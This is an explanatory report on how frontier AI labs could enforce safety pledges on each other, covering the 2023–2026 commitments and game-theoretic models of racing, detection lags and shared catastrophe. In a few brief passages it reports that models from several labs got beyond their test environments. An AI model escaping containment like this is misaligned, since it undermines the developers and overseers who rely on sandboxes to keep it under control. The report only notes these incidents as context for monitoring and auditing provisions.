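# How frontier AI labs could hold each other to safety commitments without an outside enforcer

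## What the labs have promised, and what would make a promise enforce itself

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about safety, such as testing models before release and letting outsiders examine them. In September 2026 the leaders of several labs also endorsed slowing down. No court or regulator enforces most of these promises. A lab that breaks one of those may suffer for it, but only if customers, employees or rival labs choose to react.

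Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Safety work takes time, and a lab that waits while its rivals press on can lose customers, staff and investors to them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Many of the signatories would presumably like their own employer to be careful, but one careful lab changes little if the others carry on, and it bears the losses alone.

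The labs need a way to hold each other to their promises. Whether they have one depends partly on what kind of promises they have made.

### Three kinds of promise

The simplest kind of promise is a lab's own safety policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of its models. Such policies often take an if-then form: if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company applies certain safeguards before going further. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Each company interprets its own policy and can rewrite it.

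In a parallel pledge, many labs sign the same text, and each makes the same promise, usually to the public or a government. If one lab breaks its promise, the others' duties don't change, and the text gives them no particular right to respond.

In a reciprocal agreement, each party is bound only while the others comply. Suppose three labs each agree to keep their training runs below a certain size as long as the other two do the same. If one lab exceeds the limit, the others are free to exceed it too, so the agreement itself provides the response to a breach. Arms control treaties often work this way, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared limits on AI progress to the Cold War caps on missiles.

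Labs can make matching promises that aren't reciprocal. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei had described Anthropic as "unilaterally committing", and nothing in the reported exchange made either promise depend on the other, so Anthropic's commitment would still stand if OpenAI dropped its own.

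### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

The series began at the White House in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to share information about risks and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered largely the same issues. Every signatory made the same commitments, and the document contained no penalty for ignoring them.

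In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed a more specific pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so a lab could technically keep the pledge by choosing thresholds it was unlikely ever to reach. The Seoul text, too, set no penalty and created no body to rule on a breach. The companies' record of keeping these early pledges is uneven.

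*Pacing the Frontier*, two years later, is a request, though it is often mentioned alongside these pledges. It asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Pacing here means limiting capability to what safety work can support, rather than racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed as employees, and the statement put no duty on any lab, so nobody can breach it.

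The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is stronger than shared opinion because everyone also knows that the others know it, and so on. A lab that privately favours restraint has little reason to propose it if it expects its rivals to dismiss the idea. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

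*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the morning of 12 September 2026, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the labs must pace model development. Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

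Those details make up most of an agreement. None of the three replies, as Berkowitz reported them, contained a speed, a date or a test of compliance, and Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether the labs agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei's essay came closer. ABC News reported that he hoped the leading labs could establish common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the US and other democratic governments. If each lab had adopted such limits on condition that the others kept to them, they would have had a reciprocal agreement, but the limits remained a proposal.

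#### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days later, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Trump published the document on his network Truth Social. It is two pages long, including a page for the signatures. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI carried by webindia123, quotes the document at some length and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

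Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working as intended and sees that problems get fixed.
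3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which their models got beyond a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

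The four layers reasonably describe how a careful company might run itself, but they are a weak promise to other companies. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The findings go to the company's own board. Neither ANI nor Mascellino reported any duty to share them with the other signatories, or any penalty for skipping a layer. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, which at least gives them a chance to ask each other difficult questions.

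The Accord's wording makes it a parallel pledge, in which each company commits independently of the others. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They committed to the controls whether or not the law comes to require them, and nothing in the reported text releases one company from its commitment if another breaks its own. The Accord also contains no commitment to slow down, although leaders of four of the six companies had endorsed a slowdown earlier that month.

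Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the Accord as formalized industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It is longer than the Accord and covers governments as well as companies. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

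The shutdown promise is the firmest of these, since a lab either has a shutdown mechanism or lacks one, but the text does not specify when a lab must use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that the signatories share no risk limits, and reported the complaint of the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information, including between AI companies, but they set up no way to share it and speak only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration has no penalty clause either. The signatories do commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, so this promise is about as strong as the national standards.

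Government copies of the Paris declaration differ in both signatories and wording. The Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. This discrepancy is small but unfortunate, because rivals are supposed to check whether the promise is kept.

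Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral AI, and neither includes xAI. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, so the two documents bind different groups of competitors.

### Who could enforce a promise

Governments could make some of this compulsory. Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions were turning some risk management practices into legal requirements, though most risk management remained voluntary. In the United States, binding rules for frontier labs have been under discussion for months. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in early June, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan bill in draft. Congress had enacted no such framework by early December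 2026. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. For now, the Accord leaves the American labs to police themselves.

One of the three possible enforcers of a promise is the promisor's own conscience. The closest thing a company has to a conscience is its founders' convictions, staff who may object and a board that can overrule managers. Three of the Accord's four layers are entirely internal to the company, and the outside auditor reports to the board. Almost all of the Accord's force therefore depends on each lab's willingness to correct itself. That willingness is worth something, but probably least when a correction would make the lab lose its lead.

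The other parties to the promise can also enforce it. They can stop cooperating with a lab that breaks it, withhold something the lab wants, or drop their own restraint in return.

The enforcer can also be a third party, such as a court or regulator, with the power to compel or penalise. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration does not need a manufacturer's consent to act against a medical device that uses AI. It can recall the device, order changes to its label or withdraw permission to sell it, as Rost (2026) noted when comparing six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

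A monitor observes and reports whether promises are kept but cannot punish. Rost borrowed a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which has three conditions: others can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). A monitor supplies information. An outside evaluator with a desk in a lab's office and the auditor in the Accord's third layer are both monitors, so somebody else has to act on their reports.

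An association's own tribunal is harder to classify. Suppose the labs formed an association and appointed a panel to hear complaints against members. The panel would look like a court, and it could supply both debate and a verdict. But if the members themselves had to carry out every penalty, such as refusing to share research with the guilty lab, enforcement would still come from the other parties. The panel would mainly tell them all at once whom to punish and for what. If a state court would enforce the panel's rulings, as courts often do with commercial arbitration, the panel would be relying on a third party's power.

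### Private ordering and its three means

Private ordering means rules that a trade or community makes and enforces itself instead of relying on state law. The Accord provides a little of the rule-making through its regular meetings, but no enforcement.

The labs would need a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Someone still has to notice a breach and respond to it, and the prospect of that response has to outweigh the temptation to break the agreement. The parties do not have to like or trust one another, but each has to believe that the response will come.

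Parties without a court have three main means of making a breach expensive. Reputation works through the people a lab deals with. Customers may buy elsewhere, researchers may resign and investors may ask for better terms. The business that a firm loses because others trust it less, apart from any fine or damages, is its reputational penalty. None of these people has to be a party to the promise or has any power to compel, and each of them acts for private reasons, but the lab loses all the same. A political version of this was on view within hours of the September endorsements. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". (Regulatory capture is an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.)

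In multilateral punishment, members of a group penalize a party that breaks an agreement, even if the breach didn't harm them. If one lab cheats another on an information-sharing deal, losing the victim as a customer or partner may not matter much to the cheater, but losing five labs would be hard to ignore. The weakness is that punishing usually hurts the punisher too, so each lab would prefer that the others did it.

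Exclusion takes away membership in a group and the benefits that only members get, so it can work only if the group has a definite membership and the benefits are valuable. The labs have had a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. The Paris Call is open to new endorsers and has no procedure for removing one, and the press accounts of the Accord mentioned no removal procedure either. A lab removed from either list would lose a seat at some meetings and some goodwill.

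## When keeping the agreement pays more than breaking it

The economist Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, argued that a party stops cooperating if, and only if, its immediate gain from stopping is larger than the present value of what it expects from continuing. Telser (1987), in a book chapter with the same title, added that the injured party can only respond by ending the agreement after it discovers the violation. The cheater keeps its gains until then, so the speed of discovery matters a great deal.

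Game theory can compare the payoffs of keeping and breaking an agreement exactly. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real AI labs, but invented numbers are enough to show which quantities matter and how much.

### A single decision

Suppose two labs agree to cap the size of their training runs, and each decides once whether to comply. The table shows the payoff to the lab choosing the row, in whatever mix of profit, influence and safety it cares about.

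| | The other lab complies | The other lab breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Breach | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other lab complies, breaching earns 5 instead of 3. If the other lab breaches, breaching earns 1 instead of 0. So each lab breaches no matter what it expects the other to do, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by complying.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the competitive pressure on the labs. The 0 in the table is the payoff to a lab that pauses alone. Anthropic's view, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, is that such a lab would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

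### The same decision every quarter

Real labs make this decision repeatedly, so a lab that cheats today has to consider how its rival will behave later. Suppose both labs adopt a grim trigger, which means that each complies until anyone breaches and then never complies again. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter. If d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 two quarters from now is worth 0.81 today. The detection lag, L, is the number of quarters before the other lab can respond to a breach.

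A lab that complies forever receives R every quarter. The present value of that endless stream is

R / (1 − d).

A lab that breaches receives T for L quarters. Then its rival responds, and both receive P from that point on. The present value is

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + P × d^L / (1 − d),

where the first part is the income before detection and the second is the income after it. Complying is at least as good as breaching when the first value is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) leaves

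R ≥ T − d^L (T − P),

and rearranging gives the condition:

**d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The top of the fraction is what a lab gains each quarter while its breach goes unnoticed, and the bottom is how far its income drops once the other lab responds. The term d^L is today's value of a payoff that arrives on the day of the response. If the response comes too late, or the lab cares too little about income that far ahead, the threat can't outweigh the gain. The usual textbook version sets the lag at one period. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for example, uses that version for an experiment in which people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an AI, and puts the threshold at 0.35, well below the game's 0.8 chance of continuing.

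With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so d^L must be at least 0.5. At d = 0.9 per quarter, a future payoff loses half its value after about 6.6 quarters, so keeping the agreement pays only if the lag is no longer than that. At d = 0.8 the limit is about 3.1 quarters.

Both of those labs are very impatient. An investor who wants a return of about 13% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.97, and the agreement could then hold with a lag of almost 23 quarters, or nearly six years. Ordinary impatience is therefore unlikely to break an agreement between labs.

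A more serious problem is that the race might end before the punishment arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that some lab takes a decisive lead, after which compliance no longer affects any lab's payoff. Next quarter's payoff then counts only if the race is still open, which has a probability of 0.8. The effective discount factor falls from 0.97 to 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776, and the tolerable lag in catching a violation falls from almost 23 quarters to about 2.7, or about eight months.

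### Cooperation that is possible but doesn't happen

The condition is a special case of the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient parties can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for two players whose threats are all credible. For three or more players, they needed an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

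"Any outcome" includes many bad ones. Two labs could use the same threats to sustain a strict limit on training, a limit so loose that it hardly matters, or an arrangement that favours one of them. They could also race. A lab that expects its rival to race forever earns 1 per quarter by racing and 0 by complying, so it races, and its rival reasons the same way. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are, because neither player gains by departing from it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, players with a discount factor below 1/2 defect in every equilibrium. At exactly 1/2, the cooperative grim trigger becomes an equilibrium as well, but defection remains one.

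So two labs can satisfy the condition and still race. Experiments suggest this would not be unusual. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which more than 2,400 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, mostly in games repeated for a random number of rounds. By their seventh game, people cooperated in the opening round about 14% of the time when theory ruled out sustained cooperation. The condition clearly matters, because that figure rose to about 49% when theory allowed cooperation, but about half of the opening choices were still defections.

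In the first game the gap was much smaller, 34% against 51%. It widened mainly because people with experience stopped cooperating where it didn't pay. Labs will not get six practice games, so the first-game figures may better predict how they would behave, although large companies with strategy departments differ from laboratory volunteers.

#### How sure a lab has to be of its rival

One reason for the defections is that the grim trigger condition leaves out S, the payoff to a lab that complies while its rival cheats. It compares the payoffs from complying and breaching, assuming the other lab starts out complying. A lab that isn't sure of this also has to consider the risk of complying alone.

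Suppose a lab thinks its rival will either follow grim trigger or breach from the very beginning. With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, the confidence it needs depends heavily on the lag:

- If detection takes two quarters, the lab should comply as long as it sees at least a 13% chance that its rival will too.
- If detection takes six quarters, it should comply only if that chance is at least 79%.

Both lags satisfy the basic condition, but the second agreement is so fragile that a rumour about a rival's secret training run could end it.

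Dal Bó and Fréchette used this required level of confidence to compare experiments, and found that cooperation generally rose as the requirement fell. They also used a stricter test than the basic threshold, called risk dominance. Cooperation passes this test if it is worthwhile when the other side is equally likely to cooperate or defect. For the labs, d^L must then be at least 0.6 instead of 0.5, which cuts the tolerable lag from 6.6 quarters to 4.8 at d = 0.9, and from 2.7 to 2.0 at d = 0.776. A larger loss for a lab that complies alone would cut it further. Even when cooperation passed the stricter test, only about 56% of opening choices in the seventh game were cooperative.

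Statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* may create common knowledge. That common knowledge is therefore most useful when the lag is long, because the agreement then depends mostly on the labs' confidence in each other.

#### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a game closer to the labs' situation. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more right away but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

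Participants were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, though the evidence for this was weaker. These findings were exploratory, as the preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it were not supported, but they bear directly on grim trigger. Participants retaliated without any agreement to do so, which is encouraging for deterrence. But the same tendency means that one early unsafe choice, perhaps by a player who was only nervous, can set off a race that neither player wanted.

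### Threats that someone would carry out

A threat deters nobody if everyone knows it is a bluff. Fudenberg and Maskin stressed that punishing has to be in the punishers' own interest. Grim trigger meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. Once each lab expects the other to race, neither gains by complying alone, so each will punish the other by racing.

Labs would be tempted not to carry out other punishments, such as refusing to share research with a cheater. The group would then have to threaten any lab that didn't punish the cheater, any lab that didn't punish that lab, and so on without end.

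Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that this chain can be reduced to one plan for normal times and one punishment plan for each member, so six labs would need seven plans. Whenever a lab departs from the current plan, whether by breaking the original promise or by refusing to help punish another lab, the group switches to that lab's punishment plan. If the lab dodges its own punishment, the punishment restarts. Each punishment plan works best when it is the harshest one that the members would actually carry out.

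Abreu concluded that the punishment need not fit the crime. Labs would then not have to agree on whether an oversized training run is worse than a skipped safety test. But Abreu's players can see exactly who did what. If labs have to judge each other on noisy evidence, the harshest available penalty will sometimes fall on a lab that did nothing wrong. The result also depends on players moving at the same time within each period. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (2015) gives examples of games without simultaneous moves in which players must tailor the punishment to the kind of breach as well as to the offender. Labs often react to each other's releases in turn, so a single penalty for every breach may not be enough.

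#### The temptation to forgive

Another problem with grim trigger is that it hurts the innocent lab as much as the guilty one. After a breach, both labs are supposed to earn 1 per quarter forever, but both could earn 3 by cooperating again, and the cheater will presumably point this out. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argued that players who can talk after a breach are likely to overlook it and return to cooperation. But if the labs foresee that they will forgive each other, the threat of endless racing won't deter either of them from cheating.

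The proposed remedy is to punish the cheater in a way that leaves the victim better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater has to cooperate for a while as the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. In the case of the two labs, the guilty lab would keep to the training limit while the other trained without one. The innocent lab earns 5 instead of 3 during the penalty, so it has no reason to let the guilty lab off early.

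Suppose d = 0.9, a breach takes two quarters to detect, and everyone can see whether the guilty lab is serving its penalty. A two-quarter penalty is then enough to deter a breach, because breaching and serving the penalty is worth about 2.92 per quarter on average, after discounting, against 3 for honest compliance. The guilty lab would also do better to accept the penalty, because refusing would earn it 1 instead of 0 that quarter but restart the two quarters, and it would lose more than it gained. This penalty is far milder than endless racing and a more believable threat.

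The drawback for AI is that this penalty lets the innocent lab train without limits for half a year, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. If unrestrained training endangers both labs, the innocent lab may not want to do it. A fine would avoid this problem, provided the guilty lab paid it.

### What the labs would need to know

It is easy to calculate whether a lab gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it once the inputs are known. For frontier labs, at least three inputs are very uncertain: the gain from a breach, how long it would take to detect, and the time left in the race.

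**The gain from a breach.** In the basic example, cheating raises a lab's payoff from 3 to 5. Anthropic's public statements suggest that the real temptation may be much larger. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a lab that continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Keeping R = 3 and P = 1 and raising only T has a drastic effect on the longest tolerable lag:

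| Payoff to an undetected breach (T) | Minimum d^L | Longest lag at d = 0.9 | Longest lag at d = 0.776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6.6 quarters | 2.7 quarters |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2.7 quarters | 1.1 quarters |
| 21 | 0.90 | 1.0 quarter | 0.4 quarters |

In the worst of these cases, the other lab has five to six weeks to detect the breach and respond. The formula also treats the gain from a breach as constant, but it may grow while the breach lasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only a rough measure of progress, but if AI keeps speeding up AI research, three months of hidden work will be worth more next year than it is now.

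The payoff after a breach, P, is also uncertain, but it has the opposite effect. Labs that fear a race have more reason to keep an agreement that prevents one, so if racing is so dangerous that P is −5 instead of 1, the tolerable lag at d = 0.9 rises from 6.6 quarters to about 15.

Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A lab can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and its rivals may learn of the model only at release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of detection lag and includes a disaster that would ruin both firms. In that setting, hidden internal AI models cause the lag and can make pacing unsustainable.

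The lag also includes the time a lab needs to respond after it discovers a breach. A lab that has kept its training runs small for a year may have rented less computing power and moved staff to other projects, so it would need time to return to full-scale training. If finding a breach takes two quarters and responding takes another two, L is four.

The 20% chance that the race would be decided in any given quarter was an assumption, but forecasts from inside the labs give some idea of a plausible figure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If that event decided the race and was equally likely in any remaining quarter, 60% would mean about 8% per quarter. With a discount factor of 0.97 and the original payoffs, this allows a lag of about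 six quarters.

Both assumptions may be wrong. A model that trains its successor might not settle the race, which would give the labs longer. More worryingly, the chance of a lab building such a model in any given quarter probably rises as the technology gets closer, so labs that gain more from keeping the agreement than breaking it in 2026 might not in 2028. Labs that foresee this have less reason to start cooperating, and even less if they can foresee which round will be the last.

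Each lab also makes the calculation with its own estimates, and the agreement holds only if every lab expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A lab that privately believes it is six months from a decisive lead will estimate a large T (the payoff from breaking the agreement while others keep it) and a short horizon. Its rivals, who know nothing about its latest model, may still think the agreement is in everyone's interest.

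## Models of rival labs facing a shared disaster

A lab that breaks an agreement to pace development may endanger itself. If unsafe development can cause a disaster that ruins every lab, each has some reason to hold back even when nobody would punish it for racing. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has fixed payoffs and leaves out this shared risk.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh included the risk of catastrophe in their game-theoretic model. They asked when two profit-maximizing firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

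### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't change. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability stays level with the threshold.

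Only the leading firm's capability matters for risk. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. With a constant hazard of 0.9 per unit of time, the firms have a 41% chance of getting through one unit unharmed. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

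Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Here α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2 and β = 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

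Because the hazard can change along the way, they summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the safety threshold worth the same as it is under the changing hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that constant.

### When racing is stable and when pacing is

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they expose themselves to the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both firms are better off racing. No threat of retaliation can then sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races from a level start can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

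A firm loses more by slowing down alone. Its rival's speed doesn't change, so it gives up the whole benefit of its own extra progress, (1 − g)α. In return, if it is in front, it removes the danger for a while. Against a rival that always races, slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
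|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

In the middle region, both firms prefer joint pacing, but each wants to pace only if the other does. The shared danger has turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem. This is an improvement, but the firms can still end up racing.

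*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because a shared disaster gives a lab a reason for restraint only if its restraint makes the disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can do this because the lab is ahead or because its rival slows down in response. If a lab is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down alone does not make the disaster less likely.

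### A worked example

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so the firms are in the middle region. As multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, the two joint outcomes are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 ≈ 0.345.

Pacing is worth 16% more than racing. But consider a firm that is 0.1 units of capability ahead and at the safety threshold. It could pace until its rival catches up and hope that the rival then paces too. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that this attempt is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing, against 0.345 for racing from the beginning. So the firm should race if it is certain that its rival will keep racing. If the rival does reciprocate, the attempt is worth about 0.370 by the same formulas, so a 17% chance of reciprocation is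 enough to justify the attempt.

The firms also have to start early. If they are level with each other but already above the safety threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, while the hazard remains and their profits stay flat. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold, a distance that two racing firms cover in an eighth of a unit of time. Farther above the threshold, both firms race, even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile. This result is worrying if capabilities are already well ahead of safety.

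Faster safety research helps because labs then give up less by pacing. In the example, only racing is stable if g is below 0.1, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium if g is above 0.55. Fudenberg and Koh show that greater patience can also favour pacing and never hurts it.

### How hidden models undermine pacing

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys the model publicly. A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret for L units of time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

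They write B(L) for the value of cheating in this way against a rival that follows a grim trigger. With the numbers of the example,

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−2.4s) ds + e^(0.5L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−2.9s) ds.

The first integral covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The factor e^(0.5L) is the lasting benefit of the lead. Working out the integrals gives

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × e^(−2.4L).

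If hidden progress is discovered immediately, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an open race. Cheating is worth more as the discovery lag, L, grows, and it matches the 0.40 value of honest pacing when L is about 0.61. Pacing therefore holds only if hidden progress is discovered within about 0.61 units of time, a threshold this report calculated from the paper's formulas.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it were three years, the firms would discount the future about as steeply as labs that see a 20% chance each quarter that the race will be decided. A year of racing above the threshold would carry a 26% chance of disaster, and the longest tolerable lag would be about 22 months. These numbers aren't estimates for real labs, but they show that even a severe shared danger doesn't remove the need to detect cheating.

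If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because neither wants to race ahead even in secret. But however high the hazard, both firms could still end up racing at any lag, because when they are level and each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the labs could shorten the lag.

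They also assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor risk until its release. The assumption about risk is doubtful, since unreleased models have already got out of test environments. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race would be less attractive to the lab running it, but the disaster could happen before any rival knew about the race.

### What the result depends on

The results depend mostly on four assumptions: there are two firms, they know the hazard, they care only about profits, and they see the same risk.

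The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a disaster costs firms only their future income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted some of the harm to society. But people may race for reasons that have little to do with money, such as the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han inferred from their experiment.

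This model also assumes that pacing removes the hazard, which is why a high hazard favours pacing. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider what would happen if a dangerous technology left a permanent background risk even after every firm had stopped developing it. A firm deciding whether to stop would then care about the risk that continuing would add, since it faces the existing risk either way. A severe but constant risk would not stop the race, and a higher level of background risk would prolong it, because firms that are likely to lose everything have little left to protect. So persuading labs that AI is dangerous only helps if they also believe that slowing down would make them safer.

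### When the labs disagree about the danger

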